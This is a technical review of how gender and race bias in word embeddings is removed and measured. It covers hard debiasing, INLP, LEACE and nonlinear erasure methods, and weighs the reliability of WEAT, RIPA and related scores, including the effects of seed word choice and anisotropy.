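Gonen and Goldberg compared hard-debiased word2vec vectors with the same vectors before debiasing. They also compared GN-GloVe, the version of GloVe that confines gender to one reserved number in each vector, with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. For each method, they took the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases and removed any with capital letters, digits or punctuation, along with the words that the method treats as gendered by definition. This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.

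They labelled each word male or female by its projection on "he" minus "she" in the original embedding. The most female words included "petite", "mums" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "rookie", "burly" and "hero". They then ran three tests to see whether these labels could still be recovered from the debiased vectors.

The clustering test sorted the vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without using the labels. The neighbour test found each word's 100 nearest neighbours, counted how many had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original projection. The last test trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and used it to predict the labels of the other 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries.

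| | word2vec | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first and last rows. GN-GloVe did better than hard debiasing on clustering, but its classifier accuracy barely fell.

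Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests, using first names because the debiasing methods already handle words such as "girl" and "brother" well. After both debiasing methods, male and female names still differed significantly in their associations with career versus family words, maths versus arts words, and science versus arts words. The largest of the six p-values was 0.047, for science versus arts after hard debiasing.

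The 92.5% does not measure how much prejudice remains, because some of the associations that survived are not stereotypes. "Mums" and "breastfeeding" are female by meaning and were missing from the lists of gender-specific words. The male words included "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery", which probably come from sports reports and would lie close together in any useful embedding. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* makes a similar objection, that a word's ordinary meaning can partly predict its stereotype, so it is unclear how far apart stereotyped words ought to be.

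Gonen and Goldberg describe the risk that a program trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men could learn to prefer résumés containing typically male words, even if it never used a name or pronoun. They consider this more likely to cause discrimination than a direct link between an occupation and "he".

### Why the neighbours stay

Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0, 0), "nurse" is (−0.30, 0.80, 0.52), "receptionist" is (−0.35, 0.75, 0.56) and "engineer" is (0.30, 0.20, 0.93). Hard debiasing sets the first number in each word's vector to zero. The table shows how this changes the cosines.

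| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| nurse, engineer | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| receptionist, engineer | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The occupations move somewhat closer together, but "receptionist" is still by far the nearest neighbour of "nurse". Before rescaling, removing the direction *g* changes the dot product of two words *w* and *v* by only the product of their gender components:

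$$w_{new}\cdot v_{new}=w\cdot v-(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$$

For "nurse" and "receptionist" this product is 0.30 × 0.35, or about 0.11. The rest of their similarity comes from the other two numbers, which the method doesn't change.

Gender components in real embeddings are often smaller. Yang and Feng (2020), in *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, report that in a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia, "nurse" has a cosine of −0.21 with the gender direction and "colonel" has a cosine of 0.18. "Dancer" has a cosine of 0.27 with "nurse" and 0.09 with "colonel". Removing the gender direction would close that gap only if "dancer" had a cosine of about −0.46 with it, more than twice the magnitude for "nurse".

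Some of these similarities arise because one sentence can contain several stereotypes. "Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings" gives the example "he is a handsome engineer". If writers mostly use "handsome" and "engineer" for men and "sentimental" for women, "handsome" will occur near "engineer" more often than "sentimental" does, even if nobody thinks engineers are especially handsome. This also happens in sentences without a pronoun, because an engineer mentioned in them is more likely to be a man. The embedding stores the link between "handsome" and "engineer" directly, so the link remains after both words' links to "he" are removed.

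### When projection is equivalent to unbiased text

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* appears to support the opposite conclusion. It proves that projection can be equivalent to training on an unbiased text. The proof covers methods such as GloVe and word2vec's skip-gram, which in effect compress a large table *M* of co-occurrence statistics. The entry in *M* for *w* and *x* is roughly the dot product of the vector for *w* and a second vector for *x*, called its context vector.

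For a list of pairs such as man/woman, the paper defines a text as unbiased if the two words in each pair have the same entry with every word outside the list. "Nurse", for example, must have the same entry with "man" as with "woman". If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, each context vector is a fixed multiple λ of the ordinary vector, so for a pair *x* and *y*:

$$M_{w,x}-M_{w,y}=\lambda\,w\cdot(x-y)$$

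Projection makes *w* perpendicular to *x* − *y*, which makes the right-hand side zero. The two entries are then equal.

This result holds only if the vectors reproduce the table exactly and keep their original lengths. Real embeddings only approximate the table, and hard debiasing first scales the vectors to length 1.

The method must also remove every direction that the pairs' differences span, not just their first principal component. In the earlier example, two pairs had the differences (1, 0.3, 0) and (1, −0.3, 0), and the first component was (1, 0, 0). After that component is removed, a word at (0, 0.5, 0.8) still has a dot product of 0.15 with the first difference.

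Finally, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. A word that is equally close to "man" and "woman" may still be closer to "policeman" than to "policewoman" if the second pair differs in another direction. The paper suggests that this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender.

The theorem would not rule out indirect bias even if a method met every condition. It constrains the entries for "nurse" with "man" and "woman" but places no such condition on the entry for "nurse" with "receptionist". A text can be unbiased in this sense and still mention nurses and receptionists together far more often than nurses and engineers.

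### Removing more directions

Kresin and colleagues found that removing more than the first principal component distorts the embedding and hardly reduces direct bias any further.

Removing components did not reliably lower WEAT scores either, although the first ten together accounted for more than 93% of the variation in the gender differences. Removing any single component barely changed the scores. When the team removed several together, the scores rose and fell irregularly, in a different pattern for each embedding.

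Kresin and colleagues conclude that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions. Some associations may also remain because the removed components describe how attribute words such as "he" and "she" differ, and these components need not include the directions that separate target words such as "nurse" and "engineer".

#### Learning the directions from the target words

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, finds its directions in the target words themselves. It trains a linear classifier to predict each word's gender label. With two labels, the classifier is a single vector *c*, and INLP removes that direction from every word:

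$$w_{new}=w-\frac{w\cdot c}{c\cdot c}\,c$$

The classifier is now useless, but a new one may still work by using another direction. INLP therefore continues until no linear classifier does better than always choosing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues call vectors in this state linearly guarded.

In the example with three occupations, the classifier in the second round could use the second number, which is 0.80 for "nurse", 0.75 for "receptionist" and 0.20 for "engineer". Removing that number would leave all three words pointing in the same direction, so "nurse" and "receptionist" would no longer be closer to each other than to "engineer". It would also remove any other information the number contained. An embedding with hundreds of dimensions can lose more of them and still be useful.

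Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, using 7,500 male, 7,500 female and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated male from female words with 100% accuracy before the rounds and 49.3% afterwards. The initial score was expected, because the labels came from a projection on "he" minus "she". Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, from pairs such as "mother" and "father", lowered it only to 80.7%.

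The clusters no longer matched the gender labels, and none of the three WEAT tests with names was significant. Agreement with human similarity ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489 on one test. But the neighbour correlation for occupations fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that some of the remaining correlation may not be bias. "Chemist" counts as male if it is close to other science words that originally leaned male, and its vector ought to be close to those words.

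INLP also left gender information that a linear classifier cannot use. A small neural network still recovered the gender labels with 85.0% accuracy. The classifier type that Gonen and Goldberg had used, also non-linear, did no better than chance, so their test alone would not have detected the remaining information.

#### Subtracting what the attribute words predict

Yang and Feng's method, half-sibling regression, instead predicts each target word's vector from the vectors of 446 gendered attribute words and subtracts the prediction. They assume that gendered words contain little besides gender, so that the prediction captures only gender. That is doubtful for words like "king" or "nun". There are also more gendered words than dimensions in each vector, which has a few hundred, so a weighted sum of the gendered vectors could probably reproduce almost any word's vector exactly. Only a penalty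 on large weights stops the method from subtracting nearly everything.

The method lowered the neighbour correlation in GloVe from 0.773 to 0.642, while hard debiasing lowered it to 0.688. It did worse than hard debiasing on the clustering test, where 94.1% of the words still fell into the cluster matching their label, compared with 80.5%. It also seems to have damaged legitimate gender information. On the 40 SemBias questions with new word pairs, its accuracy in identifying the pair that differs in gender by definition was only 10%, compared with 57.5% for the original GloVe vectors.

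#### When the directions overlap

In 2025, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* applied INLP to 512-dimensional vectors representing photographs of faces. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier could then predict race, gender and age from the vectors.

| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| Ten race directions removed | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
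| Ten gender directions removed | 71.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| Ten age directions removed | 30.8% | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| Chance | 14.3% | 50.0% | 11.1% |

Removing the gender directions left information about race and age almost intact, but removing the age directions destroyed more gender information than removing the gender directions did. The directions a classifier finds for one attribute can therefore carry a lot of information about another. Removing one direction was not enough to eliminate the information about any of the three attributes, and for gender it lowered classification accuracy only to 92.9%.

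### What a linear guarantee covers

INLP often removes more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) proves that vectors are linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average vector. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. If the group averages are equal, the predictor's average output is the same for every group, and it does no better than a constant guess under any convex loss (the type of error measure linear classifiers normally minimise). If the averages differ, some linear predictor can exploit the difference.

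For two groups, this means removing a single direction, the one between their averages. INLP removes the direction its classifier uses, which is generally a different one, so it needs many rounds. LEACE calculates its correction in one step:

$$w_{new}=w-W^{+}PW(w-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, *W* is the rescaling described earlier, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. This correction changes the vectors least on average of all the linear corrections that achieve guarding. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, while INLP removed 360 and still had not fully erased them.

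Groups of words can still be distinguishable when their average vectors are equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that what remains of "nurse" is (1, 1), of "receptionist" (−1, −1), of "engineer" (1, −1) and of "mechanic" (−1, 1). The female-stereotyped pair and the male-stereotyped pair both average (0, 0), so the vectors are linearly guarded. But multiplying the two numbers in each vector gives 1 for "nurse" and "receptionist" and −1 for "engineer" and "mechanic", which recovers the stereotype. A small neural network can learn a rule of this kind.

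A straight line could also put three of these four words on the correct side. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about average loss, not the number of correct answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other when the averages are equal.

The guarantee also applies only to the collection as a whole, not to every part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a classifier can still detect gender among the nurses in a set of biographies that is guarded for gender overall. This may help explain a result in *LEACE*, where a program predicted people's occupations from BERT's vectors for their biographies. The program recognised men's and women's occupations at different rates, and erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the program on the erased vectors,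 the gap rose to 0.158.

### Erasing what non-linear classifiers can find

*LEACE* conjectures that no method can prevent every non-linear classifier from detecting the group without damaging the vectors, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the group could be hidden in the vectors like a message in code.

One approach adds non-linear features to the vectors, such as the product of two of their numbers, and then applies linear erasure to the enlarged set. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in those features. Their method instead reduces a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if the vectors and the labels are independent. It does this in small steps to preserve as much useful information as possible.

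In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied their method LEOPARD to GloVe word vectors after a first pass with LEACE, keeping 125 dimensions. LEOPARD is a method for finding a projection after which male, female and neutral words have the same overall distribution, not just the same average. A neural network's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 51.8%, close to chance.

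Debiasing substantially damaged the embeddings. For each word, Saillenfest and Lemberger compared the nearest half of the vocabulary before and after debiasing. On average, 76% of those words stayed in the nearest half, compared with 50% expected from a random arrangement. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64, while two earlier non-linear methods lowered it to 0.57 and 0.58.

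They also tried to erase race from tweets, using dialect as the label. A classifier's accuracy at telling African American English from standard American English fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, but accuracy at judging whether the tweets were happy or sad also fell, from 75.8% to 70.2%.

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham proved in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that complete erasure is possible under certain conditions. Their method trains one network to produce an erased vector and another to rebuild the original from the erased vector and the group label. If the erased vector is independent of the label and the rebuilding is perfect, no classifier of any kind can recover the group from the erased vector, which still contains all the other information.

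The proof assumes that the rest of a word's meaning is statistically independent of the group, which Simai and colleagues acknowledge is idealised. This assumption fits stereotypes especially poorly. If most words about caring for people lean female, knowing that a word is about care gives some information about its label, so no method can fully preserve that meaning while completely hiding the label. In simulations, small departures from independence did only a little harm, but training on real data may not meet the proof's other conditions either.

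### Correcting the counts before training

Instead of repairing finished vectors, "Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings" changes the co-occurrence statistics from which GloVe learns them. Suppose writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones, and "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman. If engineers were equally often men and women, "handsome" would occur with "engineer" 6/7 as often as it does now:

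$$\frac{\frac12\cdot3+\frac12\cdot1}{\frac23\cdot3+\frac13\cdot1}=\frac{2}{7/3}=\frac67$$

The method, Biased Indirect Relationship Modification (BIRM), makes this kind of adjustment throughout the text. For a word *a* and a word *b* that ought to be neutral, it replaces the probability of finding them together with:

$$P(a,b')\approx\sum_{x}P(a\mid b,s=x)\,P(s=x)\,P(b)$$

Here *b*′ is an imagined neutral version of *b*, and *s* records whether the surrounding words lean masculine, feminine or neither. The correction uses the frequency of each kind of context in the whole text instead of its frequency around *b*. To classify a context, the program starts from eight masculine and eight feminine words and scores other words by how often they occur near each set, so it can classify many sentences that contain no pronoun.

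The researchers compared BIRM with counterfactual data substitution, which swaps gendered words in the text. They trained GloVe ten times with each method and measured indirect bias by running WEAT on two sets of stereotyped words, such as occupations and adjectives, with no gendered words. The table gives the median effect sizes.

| | No correction | Swapped words | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and arts, gendered words | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.20 |
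| Science and arts, gendered words | 0.89 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| Male and female names, career and home | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Occupations, stereotyped adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Maths and arts, stereotyped adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Science and arts, stereotyped adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

Swapping words reversed two of the direct stereotypes but did little to reduce the indirect ones in the last three rows. That makes sense, because turning "he is a handsome engineer" into "she is a handsome engineer" leaves "handsome" next to "engineer". BIRM reduced all three indirect effects while barely changing the embedding's scores on standard tests of meaning. But the improvement was modest, and in the last two rows the results varied so much between training runs that the methods' ranges overlapped heavily.

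The researchers also added 32,000 artificial sentences to real text. These sentences contained invented adjectives and nouns that occurred mostly with "he" or mostly with "she". Each masculine noun appeared 100 times with each masculine adjective and 60 times with each feminine one. If the program identified the gender of every sentence correctly and the two genders were equally common, the formula would make these two frequencies equal. In practice, the effect size between the invented nouns and adjectives fell only from 2.00 to 1.41.

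## How reliable the association scores are

Much of the evidence about debiasing consists of changes in scores from WEAT and similar measures. Those scores can also change for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, including the choice of words, how often the words occur, and the shape of the vector space. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) distinguishes reliability, which means that a measure gives consistent results, from validity, which means that it measures what it should. An inconsistent measure is of little use, though consistency doesn't guarantee that a measure is valid.

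### Choosing words to get a result

Researchers can sometimes get the WEAT result they want by picking suitable attribute words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* shows this with everyday target words. The difference in the table is the first target word's score minus the second's.

| Target words | Attribute words | Difference | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 |
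| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2 | 0 |

"Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "woman" and "man". The paper treats the result for "girlish" and "boyish" as inconclusive because *p* is 0.5, but "door" is again more male than "curtain" in that test. Listing "boyish" first would have changed *d* to 2 and *p* to 0.

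The extreme values come from using single words. With one word in each target list, nothing varies within a list, so *d* is always 2 or −2, however close the two scores are. "Dog" and "cat" differ by only 0.001 and still produce the maximum *d*. The permutation test has only two splits to compare, so *p* can only be 0 or 0.5 by the strict formula, and 0.5 or 1 if ties count. Longer lists make such results much harder to engineer. But the reversal between "masculine" and "man" is a difference in the cosines themselves, and a longer list reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

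The paper proposes a replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For one pair of attribute words *x* and *y*, the score of a word *w* is its dot product with the direction between them:

$$\text{RIPA}(w)=w\cdot\frac{x-y}{|x-y|}$$

When several word pairs define the direction, it is the first principal component of their differences. Unlike the usual projection, RIPA keeps the vectors' original lengths. In an ideal skip-gram embedding, the score is proportional to the logarithm of *p*(*w*|*x*)/*p*(*w*|*y*), where *p*(*w*|*x*) is the probability of *w* appearing near *x* in the training text. Researchers can therefore compare the association in an embedding with the association in its training text.

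The average gender association of 68 stereotyped words was 0.253 in the text of Wikipedia and 0.450 in a skip-gram embedding trained on it. The score for "nurse" was −0.190 in the text and −1.047 in the embedding (negative scores indicate a female association). The average for 200 randomly chosen neutral words was nearly the same in both. The comparison is approximate because it depends on two constants that the researchers had to estimate.

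RIPA has no significance test. The paper argues that a test cannot be based on the vectors alone, because an association is more likely to be due to chance if the words seldom occur together, and the vectors do not show how often they did. In theory, RIPA should hardly depend on which word pair defines the direction, so "king" and "queen" should work about as well as "man" and "woman".

### Base pairs and seed words

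Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested RIPA and other measures. They scored 320 occupations in the Google News embedding with each of the ten word pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and checked whether each occupation came out male or female. RIPA scored "surgeon" as male with she/he but as female with woman/man. Only about a quarter of the occupations kept the same gender with all ten pairs.

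The table compares RIPA with the single-word WEAT score and with a score based on how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. Kappa is 1 when pairs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The last column gives the share of switches from one pair to another that changed the score by at least one standard deviation.

| Measure | Kappa | Large shifts |
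|---|---|---|
| Single-word WEAT score | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbours | 0.29 | 71% |

On this evidence, RIPA is no more stable than the measure it was meant to replace. Scores also depend on the form of a word. With she/he, "surgeon" had a male WEAT score and "surgeons" a female one, and the results for gal/guy agreed with those for Gal/Guy barely more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.03).

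Zhang and colleagues also scored animal names with a definite sex, such as "hen" and "rooster", and personality traits that a 1974 psychological inventory classed as masculine or feminine. The average kappa between the scores and the expected gender ranged from 0.17 to 0.42, depending on the measure and the list. The poor results for traits may not be errors, since news articles need not reflect the inventory's stereotypes. A female score for "bull" is more likely to be an error, although the word may often refer to markets in news text.

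They also dispute the field's best-known analogy, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". In their view, the vectors for "man" and "woman" are so similar that subtracting the first from "computer programmer" and adding the second barely changes the vector. The program therefore returns a word that was already close to "computer programmer".

Du and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with 23 gender pairs. They used Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* pairs with equally variable scores and an average correlation of *r* is

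$$\alpha=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Alpha was generally at least 0.7, which researchers usually consider acceptable. This is compatible with the instability that Zhang and colleagues found, because alpha measures the reliability of the average over all the pairs, not of each pair's score. With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when the average correlation between pairs is only about 0.09. This is a good reason to use many pairs, since their average can be fairly steady even when the scores from single pairs are erratic.

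The same study found that consistency depended on the text used to make the embedding. The eight WEAT words for maths gave consistent scores in an embedding of the Reddit forum AskScience, but often not in one of AskHistorians. Du and colleagues also report poor agreement between different scoring rules. That may overstate the problem, since the correlations between the rules' scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, and the study's measure of agreement also falls when some rules' scores spread more widely than others'.

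In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected and examined 178 word lists, which they call seeds, from 18 highly cited papers. In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the experiments from the published description and confirmed most of the results, including that different papers' lists of female words varied greatly in how close they were to "unpleasantness".

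Methods that use principal component analysis are also sensitive to how researchers pair the words. In an invented example, "he" is (1, 1), "she" is (−1, 1), "father" is (1, −1) and "mother" is (−1, −1). The pairs he/she and father/mother differ only in the first number, which represents gender. The mismatched pairs he/mother and father/she have the differences (2, 2) and (2, −2), which vary equally in both numbers, so the analysis cannot single out gender. WEAT avoids this problem because the average male word minus the average female word is (2, 0) however the words are paired. When van der Togt and colleagues shuffled the gender pairs in an embedding of *New York Times* articles, the main direction still picked out gendered words but no longer separated male from female.

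A race direction derived from lists of Black and White names hardly separated the two lists. The names had very similar vectors, and some were on both lists.

### Resampling the lists

If no list is definitive, researchers can treat each one as a sample of the words they might have used. They can then use bootstrapping, which means drawing words at random from a list, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original. They recalculate the score with the new list, repeat the process many times, and report how much the scores vary.

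Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, compared direct bias scores for several Reddit forums. A politics forum scored higher than one for sharing pictures, but the difference was not significant given the variation between samples (*p* above 0.5). A programming forum did score significantly higher than the politics forum.

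In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding for each year from 1900 to 1999 on Japanese books and magazines. They measured how strongly words for home, work and politics were associated with women rather than men. For each year, they resampled both the topic words and the gender words 1,000 times. The associations of work and politics words shifted towards men before 1945 and towards women afterwards, while those of home words showed no significant trend.

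The team reports that its 95% intervals are too narrow to see on the graphs, which is surprising. If the scores of the 35 words in the list had a standard deviation of just 0.02, the interval for a single year would be about 0.013 wide, slightly more than the entire fitted postwar change for politics (about 0.012). The published intervals may describe the average of the 1,000 results instead of their spread. The trend could still be real, because the same words appear in every year and differences between the words partly cancel out when years are compared.

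Bootstrapping can only reuse the words on a list. It cannot reveal what would happen with words that nobody thought to include.

### Rare and common words

If a word occurs only a few dozen times in a text, its vector is updated only a few dozen times during training, so its final position depends heavily on its random starting point and on the sentences that contain it. This adds noise to the scores of rare names, which increases the standard deviation in the denominator of *d* and tends to make a real difference look smaller. That would fit the weak result for African American and European American names in word2vec, where many of the names were rare.

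To measure the effect of the random starting point, Du and colleagues trained 32 embeddings on the same text with different seeds. Reliability was poor for 0.01% of 10,000 common words and 0.1% of the full vocabulary. The experiment did not measure the variation that a different sample of sentences would cause, which is probably larger for rare names.

Word frequency can also bias scores in a particular direction. In skip-gram embeddings, a vector's squared length varies with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Suppose a target word's vector has length 1 and a dot product of 0.6 with each of two attribute words' vectors, which have lengths 2 and 3. RIPA gives a score of zero because the dot products are equal. The cosines are 0.30 and 0.20, so cosine similarity makes the target word seem closer to the attribute word with the shorter vector.

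This gap would cancel out in WEAT if it were the same for every target word. But a target word with dot products of 0.3 would have cosines of 0.15 and 0.10, a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.10. WEAT would then show a difference between two neutral words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* proves that the problem exists in an ideal embedding, but does not estimate how much it affects published results. Gender tests are probably fairly safe, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. Lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. Matching the lists for frequency or using RIPA would help.

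### What an effect size leaves out

Even without any of these errors, *d* is easy to misread. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that WEAT averages the cosines before measuring their spread. If individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.04 with two lists of eight words and 0.023 with two lists of 25. The same gap of 0.03 between X and Y would therefore give a *d* of roughly 0.7 with the short lists and 1.1 with the long ones.

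The researchers simulated data with no bias, drawing all the cosines from the same random distribution, with eight words in each list. They deliberately picked an unusual sample, with a *d* of 1.27. The average scores of X and Y differed by only about 0.05, and a plot of the individual cosines showed nothing striking. The example shows how small a difference can lie behind a *d* above 1. It does not show that WEAT often raises false alarms, because chance produces an effect this large in about 1% of such samples. The permutation test also reshuffles only X and Y, so the *p*-value does not reflect the uncertainty about which words belong in A and B.

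Tests with short word lists can also miss an association. With eight words in each of X and Y, *d* has to be above about 0.8 for *p* to fall below 0.05, so an effect that psychologists would call large may not be significant. With 32 words in each, *d* only has to be above about 0.4.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a Bayesian model that uses every individual cosine distance. For each group word, such as "imam", it estimates the average distance to each of four categories of words: stereotypes of that group, stereotypes of other groups, ordinary human words and neutral words.

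$$\text{distance}\sim\text{Normal}(\mu_{g,c},\sigma),\qquad \mu_{g,c}\sim\text{Normal}(\bar\mu_c,\tau_c)$$

The second part assumes that the averages for individual group words vary around an overall average for the category. This pulls extreme estimates towards the overall average when they are based on few words. The result is a range of plausible values for each group word's average.

The ranges were wide. In the Google News, GloVe and Reddit embeddings, religious words were no closer to the stereotypes of their own religion than to those of other religions. The words nearest to "priest" were ordinary human ones. Only the gender lists showed noticeable differences for individual words. The researchers conclude that lists this short usually give no strong reason to claim a systematic bias.

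The results for flowers and insects suggest some caution about that conclusion. Flowers and insects were only slightly closer to the pleasant or unpleasant words that people associate with them than to neutral words. Few people doubt that association, so small differences in cosine evidently do not rule out a real one. The model also has no term for individual stereotype words. If "hairy" is unusually far from everything, the model treats its distances as separate evidence, which could make the model's ranges too narrow.

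Other scores have no natural zero. Direct bias averages the size of the cosines between neutral words and a gender direction, and Mirzaev and colleagues found that it falls as the vectors get longer lists of numbers. They attribute this to cosine similarity itself, because the cosines between random words fall too. Geometry gives a rough baseline. If *n*-dimensional vectors point in random directions, the average size of their cosines is about

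$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

The absolute cosine similarity between two random vectors averages about 0.08 in 100 dimensions and 0.046 in 300. The direct bias of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported for a 300-dimensional embedding is less than twice what random vectors would give. Rankings of words by score are more reliable than the scores themselves. In the skip-gram embeddings that Mirzaev and colleagues trained, occupations kept much the same order once the vectors had at least 128 dimensions.

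Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argue that any measure of bias needs an explicit reference, such as equal association with each group or the actual composition of a workforce. Their method converts a word's associations with the groups into shares of their total and measures how far these shares are from the reference. If "nurse" has associations of 0.6 with women and 0.2 with men, the shares are 75% and 25%, a distance of 0.5 from an equal split but 0.3 from a workforce that is 90% female. They also set out eight criteria for testing such measures.

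For two groups, with an equal split as the reference, the score is the difference between the groups' associations divided by their sum. Cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 give a score of 0.20, while cosines of 0.95 and 0.85 give only 0.06. The same gap produces a much lower score when all the cosines are high, as they are in many language models.

### When all the vectors point the same way

Cosine similarity works best when vectors point in all directions. Two vectors at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a cosine of −1. If a model adds (10, 10) to every vector, they become (11, 9) and (9, 11), with a cosine of 0.98. Researchers call a space anisotropic when its vectors crowd together like this. Crowding would not change *d* if it shrank every difference equally, but a few directions with very large variation can dominate the cosines, so that differences in the other directions barely affect them.

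Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct for this with a method called whitening:

$$x_{new}=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average vector in a large reference sample, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the vectors vary together. Subtracting μ removes what the vectors have in common. The rescaling then shrinks directions with a lot of variation and stretches those with little. LEACE begins with a similar rescaling.

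The team ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models, before and after whitening. The models were GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that spreads their vectors out. For the five models that read whole sentences, they averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 sentences. The average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was 0.06 in word2vec, 0.19 in GloVe, 0.82 in BERT, 0.95 in RoBERTa and 0.997 in GPT-2. Whitening reduced this average to 0.04 or less in every model.

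Whitening raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62 on one test and from 0.10 to 0.41 on another. Before whitening, GPT-2 showed no significant difference between flowers and insects, and weapons were closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were (*d* = −0.87). Afterwards, both association tests gave the expected result, with effects of 1.13 and 1.05, so the earlier null result for flowers was due to poor measurement and was not evidence that the association was absent.

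After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost significance, 10 gained it and 48 did neither. Eight of the 12 losses were in the race tests, where significant results fell from 17 to 9 out of 21. Four of the 10 gains were in the tests with flowers and musical instruments. Ono and colleagues do not know why whitening mostly weakened the race results.

These counts exaggerate some changes and may include duplicates. One of the gains had a *p*-value of 0.0517 before whitening, so it was already close to significant. The two race tests with names from the résumé study use different lists of pleasant words, yet in both GloVe and word2vec they gave the same effect sizes, to two decimal places, before and after whitening. Both tests may have been run with the same list by mistake. If so, some of the eight race losses are the same result counted twice.

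Whitening also changed the sign of GPT-2's gender results, from −0.58 to 0.69 for maths and from −0.54 to 0.81 for science. Ono and colleagues suggest that anisotropy can reverse an association. But neither result was significant before or after whitening, so the evidence for a reversal is weak.

### Which earlier results hold up

The table shows the effect sizes for the two static embeddings. Those in brackets are not significant.

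| Test | GloVe, original | GloVe, whitened | word2vec, original | word2vec, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 1.03 |
| Race, longer lists of names | 0.95 | (0.24) | 0.67 | (0.22) |
| Race, résumé names | 1.32 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| Race, résumé names, shorter pleasant and unpleasant lists | 1.32 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.78 |
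| Male and female names, career and family | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Maths, arts | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.97 | (0.09) |
| Science, arts | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.14 | (0.59) |
| Mental, physical disease | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Young, old people's names | (0.75) | (0.39) | (0.72) | (0.33) |

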